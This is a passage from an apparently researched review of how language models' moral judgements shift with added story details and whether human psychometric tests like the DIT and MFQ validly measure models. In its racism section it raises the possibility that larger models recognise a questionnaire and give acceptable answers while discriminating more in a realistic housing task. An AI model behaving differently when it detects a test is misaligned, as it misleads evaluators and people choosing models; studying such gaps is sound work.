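| Emotion | Adds the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" on a recording |
| Relationship | The hostages are "your family" |

The model always chooses between "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader".

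Sauter and Schirmer wanted the variants to change the emphasis of a story but not its outcomes. The hostage dilemma only partly achieves this. Innocent lives were already at stake in the base version, but preventing further crimes is a new benefit. The screams might also suggest that the gang is hurting the hostages, which isn't in the base version.

Each model answered each version 60 times, in three question formats and with the two actions in both orders. This should cancel most of the position effects that Oh and Demberg found. The researchers then subtracted the share of rule-breaking answers in the base version from the share in the variant. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the base version (30%) and in 27 of 60 when the hostages are family (45%). The shift is 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule, even though the model still refuses in most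 answers.

### How far the models moved

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models in November 2025, from small open models to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most models usually kept to the rule in the base versions, and newer models generally did so more firmly than older ones from the same developer.

The variants moved nearly all the models towards breaking the rule, typically by 5 to 15 points. Stating the benefits of breaking the rule raised rule-breaking by 14 points in stories about disabling someone and by 10 points in stories about killing, but made almost no difference in the 27 stories about cheating.

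Models that followed the rules strictly in the base versions changed their judgements about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's sensitivity to context is independent of its starting point. But their data don't rule out a moderate link, and for emotion and relationships the best estimate is that the strictest models changed slightly more.

The models ran with reasoning switched off in the main experiment. Switching it on made little difference to GPT-5.1. For Qwen3-8B, it reduced the effect of stated consequences from 17.5 to 11.6 points but hardly changed the other shifts.

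The shifts go in the same direction largely because every variant adds a reason to break the rule or makes an existing reason more vivid, and none strengthens the case for keeping it. A variant that did strengthen that case could have made the gang's leader the reader's brother, or described the leader's fear. Without such variants, a model that weighs the reasons on both sides looks the same as one that favours whichever action the added text supports.

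Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions either. The variants about consequences and emotion are 10 to 12 words longer than the base versions on average, while those about relationships are only one or two words longer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show how much of the shift in judgement comes from the extra text.

### People responded to different details

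Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom read one version of each story. In the base versions, people chose to break the rule 57% of the time. The table compares the average shifts in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for people in brackets. The models' figures are averages over the 108 dilemmas that have all three variants.

| Variation | 22 models | People |
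|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 10.5 | 8.3 (4 to 13) |
| Emotion | 6.4 | 10.5 (4 to 18) |
| Relationship | 5.3 | 12.2 (5 to 19) |

The order for people is the reverse of the order for models, but the human intervals overlap too much to show which variation moves people most. The researchers also told people to answer with their gut feeling. Some psychologists think that intuition responds mainly to emotion and relationships, while weighing consequences takes deliberation. If so, the instruction may have produced part of the difference between people and models, as Sauter and Schirmer note.

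They also checked whether each model's judgement shifted most on the same stories as people's did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 13 of the 20 base versions, more than any other model. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 7, but its shifts followed the human pattern more closely. So a model can agree with people about a story and still respond differently when a detail changes.

This comparison is too imprecise to rank the models. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 33 read each version, so the human shift for a single story has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. With 20 stories, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only 6 of the 66 correlations do.

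People and models differ more clearly on some individual stories. In one, the decision is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the story stated the harm a ban would prevent, people became moderately more willing to impose one, while some models went from never banning the user to always doing so. Mentioning someone's "sleepless nights and anxiety" also completely reversed the judgements of some GPT-4 and Claude models. In another story, a soldier has orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three variations changed people's judgements a lot but hardly changed the models' judgements, perhaps because developers train models to follow instructions.

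### Adjusting sensitivity inside a model

A developer might want a legal system to ignore personal ties and a personal assistant to take them into account. Sauter and Schirmer tried to make this adjustable in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The method has three steps:

1. Record the activations for the base version and the variant of a story, and subtract one from the other. The difference should represent the added detail.
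2. Average these differences over many stories, giving more weight to stories in which the variant increased rule-breaking more.
3. Add a multiple of this average to the activations while the model processes a new story. A positive multiple should strengthen the effect of the detail, and a negative one should cancel it.

The method worked on 32 held-out stories. Without any adjustment, stating the consequences shifted the model's answers by about 9 points. In a linear fit to the results, the shift was about 20 points at the strongest positive setting and −2 at the strongest negative one. The model's scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points.

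But the adjustment may control the model's willingness to break rules rather than its sensitivity to context. The researchers also applied it to the base versions, which contain no added detail, and rule-breaking increased by about the same amount per step. A more convincing test would apply the same adjustment to both versions of each story and check whether the gap between them changes.

### Reporting a stranger, a friend or a parent

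*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies two details together, the severity of a crime and the witness's relationship to the culprit. In each story, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. Each crime has four levels of severity. The fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a department's budget by $20,000. The culprit is either a stranger or the witness's acquaintance, friend or close relative.

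The researchers asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, three separate questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it?" For all three questions, the models favoured reporting more often when the crime was more serious and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness.

The overall levels were very different, however. On average, the models judged reporting to be right in more than 90% of cases and chose to report about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. Asked about a best friend who burgles a home, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because friendship should not outweigh the duty to act, but that loyalty keeps people from reporting.

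The researchers call the gap between the models' predictions and their decisions an inconsistency, and warn that it could make the models' advice insensitive. But someone can expect most people to protect a friend and still think that reporting him is right. A conflict between what a model calls right and what it chooses would be more worrying. The six models showed little sign of such a conflict, but two of the four versions of OLMo in a supplementary test judged reporting right in 77% and 84% of cases and chose it in only 61% and 53%.

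The prompt's wording makes the models' own decisions hard to interpret. "Someone" witnesses the crime, the culprit is "their" best friend, and the question is whether "you" report it. The culprit is not a friend of the person deciding, so a model that gave the friendship little weight may have read the prompt correctly.

There is also little evidence that the models' predictions about people are accurate. Their predictions of whether people report a crime correlated strongly with four annotators' answers on 80 cases, but the annotators were judging whether the witness should report it.

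### Changing the stakes

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dilemmas that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In one dilemma, which has four versions with different stakes, the reader runs a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic and has a severely ill son.

| What the reader could do | People | ChatGPT | Claude |
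|---|---|---|---|
| Take the son off a ventilator, which would save five patients | 55.5% would | Yes | Yes |
| Take him off when this would not save the five | Most would not | No | No |
| Save him by moving him to another hospital, where he might infect nurses who would survive | Most would | Yes | No |
| The same, but the infection could kill the nurses | 47% would | No | No |

(The paper describes the second version in two ways. In one description the five patients would survive with painful lung inflammation, and in the other removing the son would not save them. The benefit is smaller than five lives in both.)

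ChatGPT's answers depended closely on the stakes. It accepted the son's death when this would save five people but not when the benefit was smaller, and it accepted exposing the nurses to an infection only if they would survive. Claude gave the same answers, except that it refused to expose the nurses even to a nonfatal infection, citing public health.

In another dilemma, the outcome is the same whether the reader acts directly or indirectly. A young man is on a ventilator that could save five other patients. The reader can remove him from it, which will kill him, or divert some of his oxygen to the others, which will kill him eventually. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT rated removing him 2 and diverting his oxygen 4, while Claude rated them 4 and 5. People distinguished the two more sharply, with most rating removal 1 and just over half rating diversion at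 least 5.

Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models are not simply utilitarian. Their results support this, since both models also gave very low ratings to taking a comatose patient's organs to save five people. But the researchers appear to have recorded only one answer per question, so some differences between versions could be due to chance.

Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, found preferences that were harder to change. They tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which two defensible values conflict. The models generally put truth before loyalty, the community before the individual, and the long term before the short term. The larger models tended to keep their choices even when told that those choices would have harmful consequences.

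This seems to conflict with Sauter and Schirmer's results, in which stated consequences moved models more than anything else. But a model can move without changing its usual choice. For example, a harmful consequence might reduce how often a model chooses truth over loyalty from 90% to 80%, and the model would still usually choose truth. The two studies also added different kinds of consequence. Sauter and Schirmer described the benefits of breaking a rule, while Yuan and colleagues described the harm of the action the model had chosen. Yuan and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

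Yuan and colleagues interpret the larger models' persistence as a sign of deontological reasoning, but the models may also have paid too little attention to the new information. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by increasing the harm in steps. Many people who put duty first would still tell a lie to prevent a massacre, so researchers would need a good explanation if a model never changed its answer.

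### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Models' verdicts shifted a good deal in some of these studies. This is compatible with Kasat and colleagues' finding that models reasoned at nearly the same Kohlberg stage in every dilemma.

In the hostage dilemma, a model might refuse to kill the leader because everyone has a right to life. If the hostages are family, it might agree to kill him because their right to life outweighs that of the man threatening them. A rater could place both answers at Stage 5, even though the verdicts are opposite.

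If models have one fixed style of justification, it should also appear in other sets of dilemmas. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Conscience conflict?*, put six long dilemmas to five open models, including Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, ten times each. An annotator assigned each of the 300 explanations to one of seven categories, such as utilitarianism, duty, care or virtue.

The models gave very different kinds of reasons from one dilemma to the next. When an engineer could save more than 50 people on a collapsing bridge by cutting power to a hospital, all five models gave mainly utilitarian reasons. When a manager had to choose between two flawed candidates for promotion, Mistral and Phi-4 mostly appealed to character. When a guard had to decide whether to admit his sick niece during a quarantine, the models appealed to a mixture of duty and care.

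This is evidence against the idea that models justify everything in the same way. It is consistent with the finding about stages, because utilitarian and Kantian arguments can both be post-conventional. Together, the two results suggest that a model's verdict and the moral theory it uses vary with the story, while its language stays at a high stage.

The evidence for this combined explanation is still indirect. Hota and Jokinen's six dilemmas differ in almost every respect, so we can't tell which details changed the reasoning. Hota and Jokinen also relied on one annotator, and their categories overlap. In two of their examples, a model decides to warn a friend about her fiancé's crimes because it would be wrong to betray or deceive her, but the annotator classed one explanation as virtue and the other as care.

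Hota and Jokinen see the changes as a lack of moral coherence, but a sensible person might also give different kinds of reasons when deciding what to do on a collapsing bridge and when deciding about a promotion, because the number of lives matters more on the bridge. The changes would be more troubling between two versions of one story that differed only in an irrelevant detail.

Researchers could test this directly by asking models for their reasons in all four versions of the hostage dilemma. Raters who did not know the verdicts would then assign each answer a stage and a moral theory. No published study appears to have done this.

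### When a shift is warranted

A change of judgement is good if the new detail is morally relevant and the direction and size of the change are defensible. Otherwise the change is a fault, and so is a failure to respond to a detail that should matter.

Almost every moral theory gives some weight to preventing further crimes by the gang, so that detail may properly affect the decision to kill its leader. A vivid description of screams is relevant if it reveals suffering that the reader did not know about, but more emotional wording for the same suffering should not change the judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether family ties are relevant. A strict utilitarian counts every hostage equally, while many others think that people have special duties to their relatives.

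Whether a relationship is relevant can also depend on the role of the person deciding. Many people would forgive a father who took great risks to save his son, but a hospital director who exposes nurses to a deadly infection to save his own son is abusing a position of trust.

Researchers can often judge which way a detail should move a verdict without agreeing on the right verdict. Two people may disagree about whether to report a colleague who pads a travel claim by $20, but neither should become less willing to report him when the amount rises to $20,000. The six models in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* generally moved in the expected direction, favouring reporting more often as the crimes became more serious.

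*Size* is the hardest condition to judge, because no theory specifies how many percentage points a detail should shift a model's judgement. Some shifts are still hard to defend, such as when a model never bans a user but always does once it is told about someone's sleepless nights. A modest harm has then completely reversed a consistent judgement. A shift can also be too small, which may be the case when a model obeys an order to stand down however much danger the civilians are in.

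Comparing versions of the same story can narrow the range of acceptable shifts in a model's judgement. For example, a model should respond at least as strongly to a threat to fifty people as to the same threat to five. Researchers can test this without deciding how strong either response should be.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Human answers are useful evidence about which details matter. If most people change their minds when they learn that a hostage is a relative, anyone who thinks the relationship is irrelevant should explain why. People will also find a model's advice strange if it ignores facts they consider important.

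But human judgements contain biases as well as insights. In the survey data that Barabadi and colleagues used, 47% of people would have moved their son to another hospital even if the move could kill nurses. Both models refused, a choice that someone in charge of a hospital could defend more easily. Sauter and Schirmer warn that a model adjusted to match human sensitivity could also learn people's favouritism towards their own group.

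The standard also depends on which people are chosen. Most of Sauter and Schirmer's participants were Europeans under 35, while those in Barabadi and colleagues' data were Iranian and mostly Muslim. Even one population can give different answers in different languages. When asked whether they would meet a judge socially to gain his favour in a court case, 65% of those who read the question in Persian refused, compared with 52% in English. A model can't match both figures, and we can't tell from either which answer is right.

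People also do not always do what they think is right. If the models' predictions about whistleblowing are accurate, a system that copied typical behaviour would advise witnesses to stay silent in about half of cases. Many of those witnesses might believe they should have reported the crime.

A model could match the average human shift for a bad reason, such as the length of the added text. Researchers could guard against this by asking philosophers with different views to say, before the test, which details should matter and in which direction. In the hostage dilemma, they would probably agree that the prospect of further crimes makes the killing easier to justify and that emotional wording alone does not. They would probably disagree about the family version, so a model could reasonably answer it either way.

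## Do human tests meet the standards of validity when models take them?

Suppose a law student and a chatbot both get a P-score of 60 on the DIT-2, meaning that each gave 60% of their ranking points to post-conventional items. From the student's score, a psychologist can also infer that she has probably spent several years in higher education, would probably do well on a test of understanding moral arguments, and would probably get a similar score next month. Decades of research on people support these inferences, so similar conclusions about the chatbot need separate evidence.

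### What a score needs before it carries over

Researchers first have to decide which quality they want to measure. Kierans and colleagues criticise the LLM Ethics Benchmark on this point. Jiao and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2025, define moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but they score models on which moral concerns the models endorse. These are different qualities, because a model can endorse a value without being able to apply it.

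The score also has to be reliable. The chatbot should get about 60 again if someone repeats the test, reorders the items or rewords a story without changing its facts. But a chatbot that always ranked the four longest items highest could get the same score every time, even though that score would reflect only the length of the items.

Tests that measure the same quality should give similar results, and psychologists call this convergent validity. If the P-score measures a preference for principled reasons, a chatbot with a high score should also give principled reasons when an interviewer asks open questions. MINT Lab reports that existing tests define moral competence in different ways and lead to different conclusions about models, so researchers can't assume that the tests will agree.

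The score should also be linked to behaviour. A chatbot that ranks people's rights above an employer's interests on a questionnaire should be less likely to help a manager hide a safety report. The link does not have to be strong, since it is fairly weak in people too. Without any link, the score has no ecological validity and would not help a company choose a chatbot.

Finally, the model should reach its answers by a process similar enough to a person's. The student may rank an item about rights highly because she has thought about why rights should limit the law, while the chatbot may do so because words like "rights" are common in texts that people admire. Both get the same points, but the chatbot may no longer rank the item highly if someone rewrites it in plain words.

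Researchers can look inside an open model for traces of the process. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) searched the internal activations of OLMo-2 7B for directions that correspond to moral concerns such as care and loyalty. The researchers found each direction twice, using two independently written sets of text. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.18 for care and fairness and 0.15 for the other concerns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity very close to 0, so the two sets of text do pick out something in common. The researchers expected a modest figure because one set had only 30 short stories. The result does not show that the model uses these directions when it fills in a questionnaire.

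### Measurement invariance

Comparing the chatbot's score with the student's requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, which is that two respondents with the same amount of the quality being measured must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

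Psychologists usually test this with a simple equation for each item:

rating = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the amount of the quality the respondent has, and λ is how strongly the item's rating depends on it. α is the rating expected from someone with none of the quality, and ε is random error.

In an invented example, respondents rate an item about whether a law respects everyone's basic rights, and ξ is the strength of their post-conventional thinking, from 0 to 10. The average rating is 1 + 0.4ξ among people. Among chatbots it is 3 + 0.1ξ, because their developers trained all of them to treat rights as important. People with a moderate ξ of 5 rate the item 3 on average (1 + 0.4 × 5). Chatbots with a ξ of 0 also rate it 3 on average, even though they have no post-conventional thinking.

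If only λ is the same in both groups, researchers can compare how ratings change with the quality, but not the groups' averages. The claim that GPT-4 reasons like a graduate student compares its score with a human average, so it requires α to be the same too.

Personality tests have failed this requirement in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality inventory. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not form the five groups of traits found in people. Even so, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how well answers to a test's items correlate, sometimes looked acceptable.

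A model that agrees with everything can score like an ordinary person. If it agrees equally with "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", reversing one answer for scoring puts the average in the middle of the scale, close to where most people score. Sühr and colleagues therefore give little weight to studies that find human-like average scores.

Sühr and colleagues go further and call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a human trait without new validation. They compare it to taking a robot arm's pulse with a heart-rate monitor. The comparison is too strong if it implies that no human test could work on a model. A robot arm has no pulse, but they accept that nobody can prove models have no personality. Researchers can check a human test for invariance, and a test that fails this check for one trait may pass it for another.

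### Who is the respondent?

Psychologists validate a test by looking at differences among many people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), for example, measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the results for 1,282 Norwegians. People who gave more weight to care also tended to give more weight to fairness, with a correlation of 0.61. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, but only at 0.08 to 0.37 with care and fairness. This pattern suggests that the questionnaire measures two broad kinds of moral concern, and it would not show up if one person filled in the form a thousand times.

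Researchers who test a model often have only repeated runs. Compare these invented P-scores:

| Respondents | P-scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 22, 28, 30, 36, 40, 44, 48, 54, 58, 66 | 42.6 | 14.1 |
| Ten runs of one chatbot | 58, 60, 58, 60, 58, 60, 58, 60, 58, 60 | 59.0 | 1.1 |

The chatbot's average has a narrow 95% confidence interval, about 58.2 to 59.8. Suppose the chatbot always ranks the longest items highest, and two items in one story are so close in length that either may be ranked fourth. Fourth place is worth 2 percentage points on the DIT-2, so the score would move between 58 and 60. A chatbot whose rankings reflected a concern for rights could produce the same ten scores. The small standard deviation shows that the chatbot answers consistently, but it doesn't show what the answers measure.

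The runs are no use for the usual checks of validity either. Researchers could test whether the higher scorers among ten people behave differently, but the five runs at 58 and the five at 60 differ only by chance. Cronbach's alpha also fails to measure the chatbot's consistency. It is undefined if every run is identical, and if each answer varies a little at random, it will be close to 0 even though the chatbot is very consistent.

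Researchers have tried several ways of getting more variation:

| What counts as one respondent | Why respondents differ |
|---|---|
| One run of a model | Randomness in choosing words |
| One run that begins with a random answer | The random answer, and how the model continues from it |
| A model playing an invented person | The description of that person |
| One model among many | Developer, size and training |

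The last option is closest to a human sample, but models are not independent of each other in the way that randomly chosen people are. For example, four sizes of Qwen 2.5 share most of their training methods and probably much of their data, so counting them as four respondents makes the sample look more varied than it is.

Models' scores may also differ for reasons that have little to do with the quality being tested. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with large human samples on tests of personality and willingness to take risks. Models tended to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. This tendency accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people.

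*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) also treated models as a population, giving 45 human questionnaires to 50 of them. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. So models differ systematically, but a shared habit of answering could produce such a dimension as easily as a psychological trait could.

The DIT partly protects against these habits. A respondent can rank only four items, so rating everything as important does not raise the P-score. N2 uses the ratings but subtracts one average from another, so adding a point to every rating would not change it. Neither index protects against a model that favours items because of their position.

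### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested reliability, convergent validity and ecological validity together. They treated each model as one individual, and left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because nobody knows what a proper sample of models would look like.

Seventeen models each took three questionnaires five times. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended". The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight items about Black Americans' position in society. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items, including statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being". The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, along with Centaur, a version of Llama trained on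 data from psychology experiments.

To test reliability, the researchers reworded every item, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. GPT-5 wrote the new items, and two people corrected them. The table shows the average share of answers that stayed the same.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | MFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 57% | 62% | 63% |
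| Reversed answer options | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Different punctuation | 92% | 89% | 88% |

Jung and colleagues judged the results for rewording acceptable because 144 Americans who answered both wordings also changed some of their answers, and most models were within the human range. The researchers were stricter about reversing the options, which has little effect on people. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test when the options were reversed.

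The results for convergent validity look better. In people, racism and sexism go together, respect for authority goes with "benevolent" sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection), and concern for fairness goes with less hostile sexism. The models showed the same three relationships, with correlations of 0.47, 0.43 and −0.37. None of the three is statistically significant in a standard two-sided test, which requires a correlation of about 0.48 with 17 models. The first two pass a one-sided test, which is reasonable here because the researchers predicted the direction. But many of the models are related, so the real uncertainty is greater than these tests suggest.

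To test ecological validity, the researchers compared each questionnaire with a more realistic task. Centaur could not follow the instructions for these tasks, so this comparison covered the other 16 models.

Each model wrote 48 reference letters for imaginary candidates, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. A program counted words associated with stereotypes, such as "ambitious" for men and "warm" for women. Models that scored higher on the sexism questionnaire tended to write less stereotyped letters.

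In the racism task, a user described as either Black or white was moving to one of ten American cities, and the model recommended five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The researchers used figures such as income, rent and unemployment to measure how much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were than those recommended to Black users. This gap also correlated negatively with racism scores on the questionnaire, so models that discriminated more in the task tended to look less racist on the questionnaire.

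For morality, the models gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each linked to one of the MFQ's five concerns. GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported the concern, and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of 100. The correlations between the advice and the models' questionnaire scores were weak or negative for all five concerns.

Jung and colleagues conclude that the tests do not reflect how models behave. Their evidence is stronger for racism than for morality. In the housing task, the gap between white and Black users ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, much more than the variation between runs. In the advice task, the share of advice that favoured fairness ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71 across models, and one model's runs had a standard deviation of 0.08. When models differ so little, chance largely decides their order, and even a perfect questionnaire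 would correlate weakly with it.

The negative result for racism also has more than one possible cause. A very small model may know too little about Chicago or Houston to steer anyone by race. Larger models know more about neighbourhoods, and may also be better at recognising a racism questionnaire and giving the acceptable answers. Greater general knowledge could therefore both raise discrimination in the task and lower the questionnaire score. The questionnaire would still mislead anyone using it to choose a model.

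The realistic tasks need validation too. The list of words associated with women includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about Kelly will usually contain more of the listed words than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph. In one dilemma about care, John must decide whether to put down his dog after it badly bit a child. Sparing the dog is scored as a choice against care, although someone who cared about animals might disagree.

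### Abstract values and concrete cases

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), compared the MFQ with a second test of the same moral concerns, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which describe concrete wrongs and ask the respondent to judge them. If the MFQ measures how much a respondent cares about loyalty, someone with a high loyalty score should judge a betrayal more harshly. The researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which did not give valid results.

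Each model answered fairly consistently within each test, but its answers to the two tests conflicted. The researchers call this hypocrisy because the models endorsed values in the abstract that they did not apply to particular cases.

Validating a questionnaire in people involves comparing many different respondents, but the study had valid results from only two models. Repeated runs of one model can't replace different respondents, because if the runs differ only by chance, there is no reason to expect one that gives more weight to loyalty to judge betrayals more harshly, even if the model applies its values perfectly. A better test would check across many models whether those that give more weight to loyalty on the MFQ also judge betrayals more harshly.

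Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with current models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites another 2024 study, by Abdurahman and colleagues, which found that models' answers vary little and that the relationships theory predicts between different measures are weak. In the closest later test, the advice task, Jung and colleagues also found little connection between the MFQ and concrete cases, although they used advice instead of judgements of wrongdoing.

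The MFQ may also be a poor fit for models because some of its items don't apply to them. One statement is "I am proud of my country's history", and a chatbot has no country. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) notes that a score may partly reflect a model's uncertainty about whether such items apply to it, or its tendency to refuse. The DIT has an advantage here because its items concern the characters in a story, so a chatbot can rank the considerations in the Heinz dilemma without having a country or a childhood.

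### Evidence that human questionnaires can work

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 and reported that the models generally met four standards of validity. The newer model in each family did better than the older one.

Their questionnaire measures attitudes to technology, not morality. Its 13 statements about shopping on Amazon cover whether product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from the site. For comparison, 248 people completed the same survey, all of whom had recently shopped on Amazon, which none of the models had done.

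Li and colleagues found that models gave nearly the same answers in every run, even when the settings allowed more randomness. To vary the answers, they started each run with a randomly chosen statement and gave it a random rating from 1 to 7. The model then rated the other statements one at a time, with all the earlier answers in view. They did this 500 times with each model.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 answered statements about the same attitude consistently, as people do, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.79 and 0.96. LLaMA-2 failed this check, with an alpha of only 0.41 for intention to buy. All four models passed a check that the three attitudes were distinct.

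The method may explain much of this success. Suppose the random first answer is a 2 for "Product recommendations help me make more informed purchase decisions". The model must then rate whether they help with more *accurate* decisions. A low rating is the obvious continuation, because a person who gave the first answer would probably also give a low second one. Alpha will be high if the model can predict which answers people usually give together. This ability is useful to researchers who want to simulate participants, but it does not show that the model has an attitude to shopping.

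Li and colleagues also tested what they call predictive and external validity. They used the ratings of usefulness and ease of use to predict the stated intention to buy.

| Respondents | Effect of usefulness | Effect of ease of use | Variation in intention explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7% |
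| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4% |

Ease of use matters about three times as much as usefulness for people, but usefulness matters more for all four models. The paper still concluded that the models matched people, because every effect is positive and statistically significant. If measurement invariance requires items to work the same way in both groups, a similar comparison of attitudes should at least find the same order of effects in both.

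None of these criteria involves behaviour outside the questionnaire. One set of answers was used to predict another on the same form, and no purchases were made. The results therefore do not conflict with those of Jung and colleagues, who also found sensible relationships between questionnaires but little connection with realistic tasks.

There is some evidence that questionnaire scores and behaviour are connected within a single model. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that made a model favour particular moral concerns, and found that these prompts could also change its behaviour on other tasks. This is more encouraging for human tests because the scores and the behaviour changed together, but the prompt may have affected each separately. A model told to value loyalty could endorse the loyalty items and act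 loyally even if its score without the prompt did not predict its behaviour.

### The Defining Issues Test against each standard

Most of this evidence comes from other questionnaires. The evidence on the DIT itself is much thinner.

| Standard | What researchers have tested on models | What they have not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Repeated runs, different orders of items and verdicts, six languages | New labels, reworded items, two versions of the test taken by the same models |
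| Agreement with other tests | One comparison with a test for school leaders, using seven chatbots | Kohlberg's interview or Lind's test on the same models |
| Link to behaviour | Nothing directly | Whether models with higher scores act differently |
| Process of answering | Whether chatbots choose meaningless items | Whether rankings follow the meaning of items or their vocabulary |
| Measurement invariance | Nothing | Whether items work in the same way in people and models |

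Scores were reliable when researchers repeated a prompt, but much less so across languages. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that this pattern is consistent with models matching the form of good answers instead of reasoning from principles. A model's poor understanding of Hindi could also explain the pattern, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

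The comparison with the test for school leaders gives only limited support for convergent validity, partly because that test measures a different quality. A better comparison would be to ask the same models open-ended questions and score their reasons by stage.

That requires someone to score the answers, and if a model does the scoring, it needs validation too. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that a judge's agreement with human raters is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because both may respond to the same superficial clue. In one study he describes, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and estimated how attracted the couples were. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couples exchanged contact details. Both had read negative words as rejection, which was wrong in these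 conversations.

Pita's remedy is to split a concept into parts, have the judge quote evidence for each part, and combine the results by a stated rule. For Stage 5, a judge might have to find one passage that appeals to a right or a fair procedure, and another that uses that right or procedure to assess the law. An answer that mentioned rights only because the law protects them would fail the second part and probably belong at Stage 4. A human could check the judge's reasons, though this method would not prove that the judge understands Kohlberg's theory.

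Researchers have studied whether models act on their own moral verdicts, for example in Reblitz-Richardson's study of the hospital worker who is tempted to report a false waiting time. But they did not give the models the DIT, so nobody knows whether a model with a P-score of 60 is more likely to report the true figure than one with a score of 40.

Researchers have neglected measurement invariance more than any other standard. Choi and colleagues have already fitted a statistical model to undergraduates' ratings, and researchers could test whether it also fits the ratings of language models. This analysis requires every respondent's rating of every item, so published averages are not enough.

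### A feasible validation study

One study could test all five standards with about 60 models and 300 adults. The models should come from as many developers as possible, and the researchers should repeat the main analysis with only one model from each family. The models and adults would all take the DIT-2 and a new version with five unpublished stories. The unpublished stories would also reduce the problem of models having seen the test in training.

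Each model would read the 12 items of every story in 12 orders that balance the items' positions, for a total of 7,200 prompts (60 models × 10 stories × 12 orders). This is affordable, given that Jung and colleagues paid $59.28 for all the answers they collected from two commercial Gemini models. The researchers would report both the average score and the spread across orders, and check whether models that score high on one version of the test also score high on the other.

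To test the process of answering, the researchers would rewrite the post-conventional items in plain words and the lower-stage items in lofty ones. A respondent who ranks items by meaning should get roughly the same score on both versions. The adults would also answer the rewritten items, because lofty language may impress people too.

To check agreement with other tests, researchers would ask the models and people to explain their verdicts on different dilemmas in their own words. Trained human raters would then assign a stage of moral reasoning to each answer without knowing who wrote it.

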